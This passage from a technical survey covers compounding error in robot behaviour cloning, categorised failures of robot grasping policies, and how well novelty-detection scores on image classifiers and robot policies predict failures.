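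A larger difficulty for robotics is that the analysis counts exact agreement. A robot's movements are described by real numbers, which a learned policy almost never matches exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) illustrates this with smooth curves. One can learn such a curve to within about 1/n from n sample points, but the chance of predicting a value exactly is zero. If every rollout contains a disagreement, a bound on the share of rollouts with disagreements is uninformative, and we need to know instead whether small errors stay small.

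Simchowitz and colleagues prove that small errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even under conditions that seem favorable. In their setting, the demonstrator is smooth and consistent, and disturbances fade exponentially, both when the system is left alone and when the demonstrator controls it. The learner sees only demonstrations and doesn't know exactly how the system responds to its actions. For some problems of this kind, any smooth, deterministic policy run for T steps has an execution error at least about 1.05ᵀ times the error achievable on the demonstrations, up to a ceiling. This factor is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200.

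The proof resembles the example of the two kitchens. Two systems produce identical demonstrations but respond differently to a displacement that the demonstrations never show. In a simplified version, the displacement x follows

xₜ₊₁ = ±ρxₜ + uₜ

where ρ is slightly above 1, uₜ is now the policy's action, and the learner doesn't know the sign. Near x = 0, a smooth policy behaves like uₜ = kxₜ, so each step multiplies the displacement by k + ρ in one system and by k − ρ in the other. Whatever the value of k, at least one of these factors has a size of ρ or more. With ρ = 1.1, a displacement of 1 millimeter can grow to 117 millimeters in 50 steps.

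Behavior cloning avoids this growth in errors if the demonstrations spread out enough around the usual path. Policies that execute action chunks can also avoid it if disturbances fade without feedback. If the system is unstable without feedback, demonstrations along the usual path may not be enough for any learning method, and errors can grow like 2ᵀ.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove guarantees for two of these ideas. If disturbances fade by themselves, sufficiently long chunks keep the error within a constant multiple of the error on demonstrations, however long the task. A low-level controller that tracks position commands often gives a robot arm this stability. For systems without it, the researchers add small random pushes to some of the demonstrator's movements but record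 the intended actions, so the data include examples of getting back on course.

Many vision-language-action models choose each movement from a finite set of values, which makes exact agreement possible again but introduces rounding errors. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) shows that the effect of rounding grows only polynomially with the length of the task if the system is stable and the policy's action probabilities change gradually from one state to the next. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) reports that identical action errors lead to larger position errors when the arm's controller is stiff and lightly damped than when it is soft and well damped.

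It is unclear how much of this growth occurs in practice. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that errors also arise because demonstrators remember things that the policy cannot see in its latest one or two images. They trained policies on automated demonstrators with and without memory in four simulated tasks. When the demonstrators had no memory, policies generally did best by replanning after every movement, which would be surprising if compounding error were the main problem. In a furniture-assembly task, measures against compounding error changed the best chunk length much less than the demonstrator's memory did. In a tool-hanging task, however, Zhang and colleagues had found that longer chunks helped even when the demonstrator had no memory. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the small training set or the demonstrator's roughly 70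 percent success rate might explain the difference. The exponential results are therefore best read as descriptions of what can happen, not as forecasts for a typical robot.

### Drift that leaves the training data

In the classical analysis, the robot makes its first error in a familiar situation, because until then it has been on the demonstrator's path. A density score therefore cannot predict this error from low density and can at most detect its consequences.

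Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, give an example from a simulated drawer-opening task. The human demonstrator moves down to the handle, pauses for several steps and then pulls. The images barely change during the pause, so a policy without memory cannot tell how long it has waited, and at each step it waits or moves with some probability. On a held-out demonstration, this policy made noticeably larger errors than one that used older images, but only around step 80, during the pause. Nothing about the scene is novel at that point, but in the policy's own rollouts the wrong choice then carried the robot outside the training data, where a density score could start to rise.

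By then there may be little time left. Suppose drift grows by a factor g per step, the alarm sounds at distance a from the usual path, and the policy can still recover up to distance r. The time between the alarm and the point of no return is

ln(r/a) / ln(g)

steps. If the mug robot's drift starts at 0.1 millimeters and grows by 10 percent per step, it takes about 36 steps to reach an alarm level of 3 millimeters. If recovery is possible up to 6 millimeters, only about 7 steps remain. At 30 percent growth per step, fewer than 3 remain. And if recovery is possible only up to 2 millimeters, the alarm always comes too late.

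Lowering the alarm threshold gives more time to respond, but lowering it too far causes false alarms in successful rollouts. If the robot often drifts by 3 millimeters and then recovers, a conformal threshold that avoids flagging most successes has to be near or above the score for that distance. Summing the score over several passes, as Römer and colleagues do, may delay the alarm further, although they expect policies to cope with brief novelty. Some failures, such as a mug slipping from the fingers, involve no gradual drift and leave no time to respond.

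A policy that has left its training data can sometimes still recover. In *Agent Priors-Guided Policy Learning*, Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2026) distinguish the region where a policy succeeds from the region its demonstrations cover, and note that policies fitted to the same demonstrations can succeed in different regions. With two demonstrations per task, their policies succeeded in 89.6 percent of attempts outside the demonstrated conditions, compared with 37.9 percent for policies that all used one fixed way of relating positions to objects. The same drift can therefore make one policy fail but not another, even though a density score on the raw observations would be the same for both.

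### Drift that stays inside the training data

Errors can also accumulate while every input stays familiar. Suppose a program has to alternate between 0 and 1, sees only its own previous output, and makes a mistake 1 percent of the time. After one mistake it continues to alternate, but out of phase, so every output is wrong until a second mistake puts it back in phase. Over 100 steps, it gives about 29 wrong outputs on average, even though its input is always a 0 or a 1, both of which it saw many times in training. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example with the same arithmetic to show that errors can grow quadratically with the number of steps when the error rate is small.

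A robot can get out of phase in a similar way. Suppose the mug robot closes its fingers beside the handle, lifts its empty hand and moves toward the shelf. If the hand usually hides most of the mug from the camera, the embedding may look like that of a successful transfer. Or suppose the demonstrations include tall and short mugs, and the robot reaches for a short mug at the height for a tall one. The mug and the height are both familiar, and only the combination is wrong. A density score will detect the error only if the embedding represents the relation between mug and height precisely enough.

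The usual remedies for compounding error tend to increase this kind of drift because they deliberately make error states familiar. DAgger records the situations in which the policy goes wrong, and random pushes during demonstrations have a similar effect. This familiarity is often useful for monitoring, since the novelty score should stay low at a 3-millimeter offset if the policy has learned to correct it. But a mug robot that has learned to reopen its fingers and repeat a missed grasp can keep failing until its 60 seconds run out, and each attempt may resemble a demonstrated retry.

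DAgger creates a further problem for scores that treat the whole training set as normal. Its data include every situation the policy reached, even in attempts that were about to fail, labeled with the action the expert would have taken. With a density score fitted to these data, the situations leading up to a failure would score as typical. Fitting the score only to successful rollouts of the final policy avoids this, although those rollouts may still contain retries.

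### How action chunks change the timing

With action chunks, the policy makes fewer decisions. If the robot executes 8 movements per pass, a 100-step task takes 13 passes instead of 100. If each pass went wrong 1 percent of the time, 12 percent of rollouts would contain an error, compared with 63 percent for 100 passes. But if each of the 8 movements in a chunk still goes wrong 1 percent of the time, about 63 percent of rollouts will again contain an error.

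Lazzati and colleagues argue that chunks help mainly because they base movements on older images, rather than because they reduce the number of decisions. In their view, an older image contains less accumulated error and is therefore closer to the training data. They compared chunks with delayed policies, which choose a new movement at every step but base it on an image from several steps earlier. On 90 simulated tasks, the average success rate was 69 percent for a policy that used the current image at each step, 89 percent with chunks and 94 percent with a delay. In the tool-hanging task, however, chunks reached 75 percent and delayed policies only 52 percent, so delay does not fully explain why chunks help.

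Older images are a disadvantage for a monitor, because a score computed only when the policy makes a new prediction misses everything that happens while the robot executes the chunk. In the earlier example with 10 percent growth, the robot had about 7 steps between the alarm level and the point of no return. If the drift keeps growing at that rate during a chunk, a monitor that checks every 8 steps would catch it in time in about nine cases out of ten. At 30 percent growth, it would catch only one in three. Scoring new images during the chunk would remove this delay, but an alarm would help only if the robot could also interrupt the chunk.

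## Inspections of failed attempts: contact, grasp and progress errors under normal conditions

The theory of error growth describes how an attempt can go wrong in a familiar scene, but not how often robots slip, miss or stall. Several research groups have reviewed failed attempts one by one, usually on video, and categorized each one. Most of these groups wanted to improve a policy, not a monitor, so their categories describe physical events. We have to work out separately whether a novelty score could have detected the failures in time.

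### Grasping from a pile

In *Anchoring Attention in Clutter*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA to empty a bin with a dexterous robot hand. Five to seven objects of one kind lie in a random pile, and the robot has to move them into a box one at a time. A separate program selects the next object and colors it in on the camera image. An attempt fails if the hand picks up no object or more than one.

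These tests took place under familiar conditions. The objects and lighting were the same as in the 1,800 demonstrations, and although the piles were new, the demonstrations also contained random piles. The policy succeeded in 67.5 percent of attempts, averaged over 20 bins. The researchers then inspected every failure. Their percentages fit 61 failures in 179 attempts:

- In 39.3 percent (24 failures), the hand touched the object but lost it during the lift, for example because the surface was smooth or some fingers had not closed.
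- In 36.1 percent (22 failures), the hand went for the seam between two touching objects and picked up neither or both.
- In 21.3 percent (13 failures), the hand closed above the object or hit the floor of the bin.
- In 3.3 percent (2 failures), the policy moved on to the next object too early or too late.

A perfect detector of changed scenes would have missed all 61 failures. A feature-density score might do better, because the position of the hand also affects the embedding. It would probably do best on the seam grasps, where the hand is visibly in the wrong place before it closes. The height errors are harder to detect because color images show depth poorly, and Zhang and colleagues suggest depth ambiguity as a cause of these errors. In many of the slips, the image may look normal until the object starts to move. Even then the score may not rise much, because the object falls back into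 a randomly arranged pile, and an empty hand above that pile looks a lot like the start of an ordinary attempt.

In *MoDex*, Xiong, Xie and colleagues (2026) also inspected failed grasps, but under novel conditions. They trained a policy entirely in simulation to pick up two objects at once with a robot hand, then tested it on 20 real objects it had never seen. When the objects lay close together, the policy succeeded in 55 percent of trials. Of the failures, 47 percent occurred because a finger touched one object early and pushed it away, 42 percent because the hand never got a stable hold on both objects, and 11 percent because an object slipped out after the lift. Because every object was new to the policy, a perfect novelty detector would have raised an alarm in every trial, whether it succeeded or failed.

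Xiong and colleagues count a slip only after both objects have left the table, so the smaller share of slips does not mean that contact went better. An early touch that pushes an object away is a contact error too. Contact is hard to monitor because the hand often hides it from both cameras and the robot has no touch or force sensing. The robot also executes five movements before it uses a new image, which takes about 1.7 seconds at the training data's rate of three movements per second.

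When objects are moving, there may be no time for a warning. *F2F-AP* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes slips, misalignment, loss of balance and badly timed grasps, but gives no counts. In one task, the gripper has less than 0.4 seconds to close on a passing toy car, and delays in the camera, policy and controller add up to as much as 0.375 seconds. If the gripper closes at the wrong moment, an alarm based on the same camera will usually come after the car has gone.

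### Carrying on after a missed grasp

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Recover*, collected failures from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated household tasks. They ran six kinds of policy on 130 tasks from the standard starting positions, without disturbing the scene or injecting faults, so these failures also began under familiar conditions. They gathered 2,178 failure scenarios, although such failures can be rare. In the standard tasks, one of the policies succeeded in 97.1 percent of attempts and another in 86.5 percent.

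In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the robot fails to grasp a black bowl but moves its empty gripper along the usual path to the plate, as if it were holding the bowl. In another, the robot is told to open the top drawer of a cabinet but makes a placing motion near the plate. They conclude that policies do not reliably check whether an action has worked. They present both examples as typical but do not report how often each kind of failure occurs. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) has a separate category, "state mismatch", for failures like the one with the bowl.

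A robot's finger positions often show that its gripper is empty, because the fingers close further than they would around an object. The policies in LIBERO-Recover receive the robot's own state as an input. The robot carried on anyway, which suggests that this information had little influence on its actions, although it may still have been present in earlier layers of the network. If so, a density score on those layers could rise while one on the last layer stays low.

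Liu and colleagues sort the failures into four levels by what the robot would have to do to recover. At the first level, the scene is nearly as it should be and the robot only has to try again, for instance after a missed grasp that left the object in place. At the fourth, something unrelated to the task is now in the way, and the robot has to clear it first. Failures at the harder levels are less common. One policy, π0, recovered from between 39 and 56 percent of first-level failures, depending on the group of tasks, but from at most 8 percent of fourth-level failures.

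A density score is worst at detecting the failures that change the scene least, which are also the ones the policy can most easily recover from. By the time the scene looks clearly unusual, a warning may come too late for the policy to recover.

Restarts from saved states support the same conclusion. Averaged over the policies, restarts from before the failure succeeded 15 to 38 percent of the time across the four groups of tasks, compared with 0.3 to 7 percent for restarts from after it. Liu and colleagues suggest that repeated unsuccessful attempts push the robot into increasingly unfamiliar states. If so, a density score may well rise eventually. A late alarm could still be useful if it calls a person, who can put the bowl back.

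### Competent movements toward the wrong goal

Sometimes most failures come from errors other than grasping. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) records the first error from which the robot did not recover in each failed trial. The VLA π0.5 failed in 125 of 150 trials. This first error was going for a wrong or random object in 86 of the failures, a reasoning or planning error in 38, and a grasping error in only one.

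The share of failures due to grasping depends heavily on what else the policy has to do, which explains the contrast between π0.5 and the bin-emptying robot. A separate program chose the object for the bin-emptying robot, so its policy had little opportunity to choose a wrong one. The trials with π0.5 also included tasks with several steps, obstacles or a need for memory.

*Spa-Bench* (2026), a test of VLAs on real robots, sorts failures into nine categories, with a separate breakdown for familiar arrangements of objects. The categories include choosing the wrong kind of object, choosing the wrong one of several similar objects, never starting to move, and running out of time. Each can happen without any unusual images. If the mug robot is told to shelve the blue mug and shelves the white one instead, every frame may look like part of a successful attempt.

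### Faults with known causes

In most real failures, nobody can be certain of the cause. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, avoid this problem by causing the failures themselves. In a simulator, a scripted program, not a learned policy, picks up an object and places it elsewhere. It succeeds in at least 95 percent of undisturbed attempts, so when an attempt fails after the researchers introduce a fault, the fault is very probably the reason. They collected 2,200 failures of each of three kinds:

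- In detection failures, the robot cannot find the object. Something covers 40 to 95 percent of it, it is absent, the light is dim, or the instruction uses a name that the robot does not know.
- In grasp failures, the object leaves the gripper during the lift. The researchers reduced the grip force to between 20 and 80 percent of normal, made the object 1.5 to 4 times as heavy, or lowered the friction of its surface.
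- In placement failures, the container is closed, at least 70 percent full or out of reach.

For each kind, Pathak and Krishna trained classifiers to identify the cause from either camera images or force data (the forces at the wrist and the opening and force of the gripper). If a classifier succeeds, the sensor data must contain information about the cause, but that information could come from an accidental feature of the simulation. To check for this, they scrambled the labels, which should reduce accuracy to chance. They also tested on camera angles and scene appearances absent from training, and kept training and test cases in separate simulation runs.

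| Kind of failure | Data | Accuracy | Always naming the most common cause | Accuracy from new camera angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Images | 91.0% | 31.5% | 81.3% |
| Grasp | Images (best classifier) | 54.5% | 34.7% | 50.6% |
| Grasp | Force data | 98.6% | 34.7% | Not applicable |
| Placement | Images | 99.8% | 39.7% | 60.5% |

Pathak and Krishna do not count the 99.8 percent placement result as evidence. One of the faults moves the container, and the classifier had learned where the container appears in the picture. That cue no longer worked from a new camera angle.

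The difference between detection and grasp failures is largest before the robot moves. A single image taken before the attempt was enough to identify the cause in 91.2 percent of detection failures but only 36.6 percent of grasp failures, which is about the same as guessing. Like the dish soap on the mug's handle, changes in friction, weight and grip force are not visible before contact, so no density score on these images could detect them.

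Pathak and Krishna acknowledge that part of this result follows from the experiment's design. The simulator's images do not show friction or weight, whereas a real camera may pick up hints such as a sagging arm or the look of a heavy object. The experiment also measured how much the later images reveal, and even with video of the whole attempt, the image classifiers leveled off at about 55 percent.

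The classifiers were given only failures and had to name the cause. Telling failures from successes is a different task, so these percentages are not alarm rates. An image-based monitor may detect a dropped object without being able to tell whether it was heavy or slippery. The high figure for detection failures, on the other hand, can overstate what a monitor would detect. If the only fault is an unknown name in the instruction, the scene presumably looks normal. A classifier that chooses only among causes of failure can identify this cause by elimination, but a monitor would have to distinguish the scene from those of successful attempts.

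Pathak and Krishna also tested whether six openly available vision-language models could diagnose the failures. From images of grasp failures, none did better than always naming the most common cause, which was right in 40 percent of the test cases. Given the force data as ten lines of text instead, four of the six reached 46 to 54 percent. With only about 35 test cases of each kind, small differences mean little, but the models were clearly far below the 98.6 percent accuracy that the data allow. Their stated confidence did not indicate whether they were right.

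The last part of the study concerns what a robot should do once it knows it has failed. Suppose a correct repair costs 1 unit, a wrong one 11 in total, and a question to a person 3. If the robot's diagnosis is right with probability p, acting on it costs 11 − 10p on average. The simulated person gives the right answer 80 percent of the time, a vague one 15 percent and a wrong one 5 percent, so asking costs 6 − 1.5p on average. Asking is therefore better when p is below about 0.59. Most of the models were well below this level when they had only images, and one question raised the final accuracy of four of them to between 70 and 81 percent. When a question cost 6 or more, reading the force data for 0.5 units became the best choice for four of the six models. None of the models sensibly adjusted how often it asked when the cost of a question changed.

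### Limits of the failure counts

The samples are small. If we treat the 61 failures in the bin-emptying test as independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of slips runs from about 28 to 52 percent. A repeat of the experiment could easily reverse which is more common, slips or seam grasps.

Studies also differ in what they count. *Failing Forward* (2026) divides 150 failed episodes into 424 attempts and classifies 63.0 percent of the attempts as failed grasps and 3.8 percent as early releases. A robot that misses the same grasp four times adds four failures to this kind of count, but only one to a count of first errors. In both *Failing Forward* and *LIBERO-Recover*, a vision-language model produced the initial labels and people then checked them.

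A failure often has more than one plausible label. If an object slips because the hand gripped it near the edge, the cause could be friction or aim. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) has an explicit rule that reviewers label the first error the robot did not later correct, rather than the consequences of that error. To test agreement, three people independently labeled 30 failed episodes. All three agreed on each of the three episodes in the category of misaligned or empty grasps, which is encouraging but covers very few cases. Most inspections don't report a test of agreement.

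The main limitation for monitoring is that the inspections did not test a feature-density score on the bin, two-object and LIBERO-Recover failures or on the injected faults. The physical description of a failure narrows down when a score could react, but only a detector test can show whether it does.

### Which failures a density score could catch

The next table sorts failures by what the sensors and the embedding show. It assumes a score that uses recent camera images and the robot's position, but no force or touch data. The examples again use the mug robot. The times are the earliest possible, not predictions for any particular score.

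| What the monitor has to work with | Example | Earliest possible alarm | Extra signal needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause visible beforehand | A box hides most of the mug | First image | Past outcomes in similar scenes, to tell harmful novelty from harmless |
| Only the consequence visible | Dish soap on the handle | When the mug starts to slide | Force or touch |
| Cause visible in the image but lost in the embedding | A full mug that the encoder treats like an empty one | When the mug slips or spills | Wrist force, or a separate image model |
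| Neither cause nor consequence visible | The fingers crack the handle on the side away from the cameras | Never | Force or touch |
| Familiar movements toward the wrong goal | The robot shelves the white mug instead of the blue one | Possibly never | A check of the chosen object against the instruction |
| Familiar position, no progress | The open fingers stay around the handle until time runs out | Possibly never | A progress estimate or a timer |

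The same failure can belong in different rows depending on the equipment. A camera on the wrist shows that the gripper is empty on its way to the shelf, but one behind the hand might not. Many of the slips in the bin-emptying test belong in the second row, though the hand's joint positions might show earlier that the fingers haven't fully closed.

Force sensing would give an earlier warning in the second row, but how much earlier depends on the fault. A weak grip could be detected as soon as the fingers close, and extra weight when the lift begins. Low friction might be detected only when the object starts to slip, and the robot then has very little time to tighten its grip, even with a perfect sensor.

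There is only indirect evidence for the third row. Zhang and colleagues measured attention, the weights that the action part of the network gives to different parts of the image. After standard training, the average weight on the target object was only about half of that on the background. Coloring in the target barely changed this ratio for varied objects and lowered it to 0.41 for identical ones. Adding a term that directed attention to the target raised the success rate from 45 to 64 percent. It is therefore likely that the image features contained the target's position and that the action part of the network made poor use of it. A score near the input may detect things that a score on the last layer cannot, but it may also react to more irrelevant details.

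A density score's ability to detect a wrong goal depends partly on which past successes designers compare each attempt with. If they pool successes from all tasks, a placing motion near the plate looks normal even when the instruction is to open a drawer. The motion may stand out if they use only successes under the same instruction, but this requires enough successes for every instruction and doesn't help with new instructions, which have none.

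The bin-emptying policy also estimates how much of the current grasp and transfer it has completed, which could help detect stalled attempts. Zhang and colleagues tested this estimate on recordings in which a person steered the robot and sometimes paused or missed a grasp. The estimate stayed nearly constant in all 100 pauses and correctly did not rise after 82 of 100 missed grasps. With identical objects, it was correct after only 72 percent of the misses. A monitor could raise an alarm when the estimate stops rising for too long, but it would need to allow for pauses, since successful attempts may contain them too.

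## Image-classifier experiments: unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

To test a novelty score against real failures, researchers need many attempts with known outcomes, which take a long time to collect on a robot. An image classifier is a network that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list, and researchers can check tens of thousands of its answers against the correct labels in minutes. They therefore measured the mismatch between novelty and error on classifiers first, and most of the basic results date from 2022 to 2024.

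### A perfect novelty detector on 54 test sets

A classifier's monitor can be judged by how well it separates unfamiliar images from those that resemble the training data, or by how many wrong answers it discards and how many right ones it keeps. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that the monitor's real purpose is to discard errors and that novelty is only a proxy for error.

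The experiments tested how good the proxy is using three familiar datasets, two of small photographs and one of house numbers. Each was paired with nine unfamiliar datasets. Three of the nine contained categories absent from training, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are small changes meant to mislead the classifier. Testing two networks on each pair gave 54 combinations.

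Guérin and colleagues first used the known labels to simulate a perfect novelty detector. On new categories, all of its alarms were correct, because a classifier cannot correctly label an image from a category missing from its list. The detector still missed more than 7 percent of the errors in most of these combinations, because the classifiers also mislabeled some familiar images. On altered and attacked images, it missed a larger share of the errors and rejected many correct answers.

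In one of their examples, a network labeled 93.7 percent of a set of ordinary test photographs correctly, and its accuracy fell further the more the researchers brightened them. The last two columns below are calculated from these accuracies, assuming an equal mix of original and brightened images and a detector that flags every brightened image and no other.

| Brightness factor | Accuracy on brightened images | Alarms that are correct | Errors caught |
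|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.4% | 20% | 76% |
| 3 | 55.2% | 45% | 88% |
| 4 | 37.9% | 62% | 91% |

At a brightness factor of 2, four out of five alarms are false, even though the detector always judges correctly whether an image has been brightened. Guérin and colleagues also use the example to ask at what brightness an image becomes out-of-distribution, and there is no natural answer.

They then compared six real monitors, including one based on Mahalanobis distance. The ranking depended on whether the goal was to catch errors or novel images. Outside-the-Box, which encloses the training features in boxes and rejects anything outside them, caught the largest share of errors but not the largest share of novel images. Someone who chose a monitor by its novelty results could easily pick one that catches fewer errors.

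For the other five monitors, Guérin and colleagues used the threshold that best balanced precision and the share caught, a threshold that a user would not know in advance. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, make a related criticism that benchmarks often set a separate threshold for each unfamiliar dataset, whereas a system in use needs a single threshold for all its inputs.

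In a final experiment, Guérin and colleagues fitted a simple version of Outside-the-Box only to training images that the network labeled correctly. The average share of errors it caught rose from 75 to 77 percent, with almost no loss of precision. This gain is small but statistically clear, and it supports the common practice of storing only successful rollouts in robot monitors, which follows the same principle.

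### Changes of appearance and changes of category

The results for new categories and brightened images differ because a classifier can still recognize a familiar object that looks different. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) gives the example of a vision system that learned to recognize cars by day. The system has no correct label for a bicycle, which is a change of category (semantic shift). It may still recognize a car at night, which is a change of appearance (a form of covariate shift). A good failure monitor would flag every bicycle but only the night-time cars that the system gets wrong.

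In practice, detectors tend to react strongly to appearance. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* reported this in 2022, but many test sets changed category and appearance together, which made the two effects hard to separate. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built a test set to separate them in *ImageNet-OOD*. ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs whose standard version has 1,000 categories. The researchers chose 31,807 images in 637 other categories from a bigger version, so the new images came from the same sources as the old ones and looked similar in style. They also removed ambiguous categories by hand, such as violas, which are hard to tell from violins in a photograph.

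Yang and colleagues then ran nine detectors, including Mahalanobis distance and a nearest-neighbor score, on 13 networks. The simplest was the classifier's confidence, the probability it assigns to its top answer. The table shows the AUROC of these three detectors for separating correct answers from errors. The correct answers in each column come from the kind of image named at the top. The errors are the wrong answers on those images plus every answer on photographs of new categories.

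| Score | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted photographs | Artistic renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

Confidence outperformed all eight other detectors in every column. On sketches, the two feature-based scores did no better than chance, partly because they are high for sketches whether or not the classifier labels them correctly. When Yang and colleagues compared sketches of known categories with photographs of unknown ones, the sketch had the higher nearest-neighbor novelty score in about three out of four pairs.

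Three of the newer detectors reacted more to artistic renditions than to new categories, even when both were at similar visual distances from the training images. Yang and colleagues compared them at similar distances, as measured by a separate network trained without labels, because a sketch may look less like the training photographs than a photograph of an unknown object does.

Even a harmless zoom can change a novelty score considerably. Yang and colleagues enlarged a photograph of an ostrich, which the classifier still labeled correctly with 98 percent confidence. Three newer detectors scored the original as more familiar than 99 percent of the images from new categories, but two of them scored the enlarged version as more familiar than only about 61 percent. The researchers also tried detectors on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. The detectors still tended to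 score blurred images as novel and noisy ones as familiar, so part of what these scores measure comes from the structure of the network and the statistics of the image, not the training data.

### Judging novelty relative to a particular model

Researchers disagreed about whether a detector should accept all images of familiar objects in an unfamiliar style, such as sketches, or reject them all. *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Averly and Chao, 2023) proposes that a detector should accept an image if the classifier in use labels it correctly, and reject it otherwise. The same sketch can then be acceptable for one classifier and unacceptable for another.

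In their measurements, a standard network called ResNet-50 labeled 76 percent of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 36 percent of artistic renditions. A network of similar design from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, scored 60 percent on the photographs and 61 percent on the renditions. The renditions cover only 200 of the 1,000 categories, so these figures are not strictly comparable. A change of style is a strong sign that ResNet-50 will make more errors, but it appears to be almost no help in predicting the CLIP network's errors.

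Averly and Chao set each detector's threshold to accept 95 percent of the correctly labeled familiar images, which resembles a conformal threshold set for a 5 percent false-alarm rate. On artistic renditions, the false-alarm rate for ResNet-50 rose to 14 percent with the confidence score and to 53 percent with ViM, a detector that combines features with the classifier's outputs. ViM also caught 96 percent of the errors, compared with 66 percent for the confidence score. Out of 1,000 renditions, ViM would reject about 611 wrong answers and 190 right ones, while the confidence score would reject about 420 wrong answers and 51 right ones. Which detector is better depends on how much worse an error is than an unnecessary rejection.

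*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) points out that the proposal defines the goal but provides no method for reaching it. The proposal also requires correct labels for the new images and a new evaluation whenever the classifier changes. Both take little work for images but a lot for robots.

### Later results on larger test sets

Wang and colleagues examined outlier exposure, a method that also trains the network to make low-confidence predictions on a collection of unrelated images. On six small test sets, it raised the average AUROC for detecting novelty from 0.94 to 0.99. On larger ones, it lowered the average from 0.83 to 0.79 or 0.72, depending on which unrelated images the researchers used. They found that the method worked well when the unrelated images resembled the novel test images.

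They also devised a measure, outlier-aware accuracy, that gives credit for labeling an altered image correctly instead of requiring the classifier to reject it. The confidence score was slightly worse than two newer scores by AUROC but slightly better by outlier-aware accuracy, at 0.661 compared with 0.658 and 0.655. These differences are too small to recommend one score over another. Outlier-aware accuracy gives no credit for rejecting a familiar image that the classifier gets wrong, so it leaves out failures on familiar images.

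Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, question whether feature-based scores can reliably detect novelty. They trained a network to recognize airplanes, cats and trucks with 95 percent accuracy, then showed it dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped almost completely because the network had not been trained to tell them apart. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537.

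Next, they investigated how much of the problem a better score could solve. They trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and novel images. Ordinary novelty detectors have no access to the novel images, so they treated the classifier's performance as a ceiling. On the difficult ImageNet-OOD images, even a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data left an error of more than 5 percent, which they attribute to overlapping features. Irrelevant features caused much of the remaining gap. Keeping only the most useful directions in the feature space improved the performance of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But choosing those directions required examples of the novel images, and the best directions for one kind of novelty made the score worse at detecting others.

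Li and colleagues also found a practical problem with using density to detect novelty, in addition to the theoretical objections. They fitted Gaussian distributions to the features of familiar images, then deliberately made the fit worse. Novelty detection improved steadily as the density model became less accurate. Working to estimate density better may therefore help little, or even make detection worse.

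Their conclusion that the whole approach is "fundamentally flawed" seems somewhat too strong for practical purposes, since they acknowledge that these methods sometimes achieve reasonable results and that extensive pretraining generally helps. But their experiments do show that a low novelty score is weak evidence that an input is familiar, especially when the new objects resemble the old ones.

### The case for detecting unknown categories

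Novelty detection can still be useful for purposes other than predicting errors. Yang and colleagues mention systems that keep learning and need to recognize new categories to collect examples of them. The owner of the mug robot might likewise want an alarm about a kitchen knife among the mugs, and that alarm would be correct whether or not the robot could put the knife on the shelf.

Judging a detector only by whether the classifier's answers are correct also has a weakness, because the detector is credited for accepting a lucky guess. If a classifier happens to label a badly blurred cat correctly, Averly and Chao's ideal monitor accepts the answer, although a cautious user might prefer a warning. Detecting wrong predictions and detecting unfamiliar inputs are both legitimate goals, but a good result on one is poor evidence about the other.

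It can also be unclear whether an input belongs to a new category or is an unusual example of a known one. Yang and colleagues describe a classifier that has learned only "dog" and "vehicle". A cat belongs to a new category if the first label means dogs, but is an unusual example of a known category if the network has in effect learned to separate animals from vehicles.

### What carries over to robots

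The limits of a perfect novelty detector also apply to robots. The sensitivity to zoom, blur and style probably carries over, because many policies use similar image networks. Its strength may differ, since a policy learning to produce movements can discard different details than a classifier learning to name objects does.

A classifier without a label for glass mugs is bound to get them wrong, but a robot policy that has never seen one may still produce the right movement. Overlapping features can even help the robot. A classifier calls a dog a cat if the two have the same features, whereas a robot that reaches for a glass mug in the same way as a ceramic one, because their features match, may be doing exactly what the task requires.

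The confidence score is also hard to apply to robot policies. Many policies output continuous movements, not a list of answers with probabilities. Some vision-language-action models choose from a finite set of movements, but a low probability may just mean that several movements would work equally well.

The largest difference is that a robot acts in a loop. A classifier makes at most one error per image, and a monitor can withhold the answer before anyone uses it. The mug robot processes many images per attempt and can correct a bad movement a second later, so an alarm may correctly flag a bad movement in an attempt that still succeeds. Uncorrected errors can compound, which may raise the density score. Classifier experiments leave out this effect, so they may underestimate how many robot failures the score eventually detects. They may also overestimate how useful those detections are, because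 they leave out the time a robot needs to react.

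## Perturbation experiments: how often policies succeed in changed scenes

Researchers can test how much novelty is harmless to a robot policy by changing one aspect of a scene, letting the policy attempt the whole task and counting the successes. Simulators make this practical because a program can move a lamp or a camera thousands of times and check every outcome. The counts show a limit on how well even a perfect novelty alarm could predict failure, although they involve no novelty score.

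### Seven kinds of change

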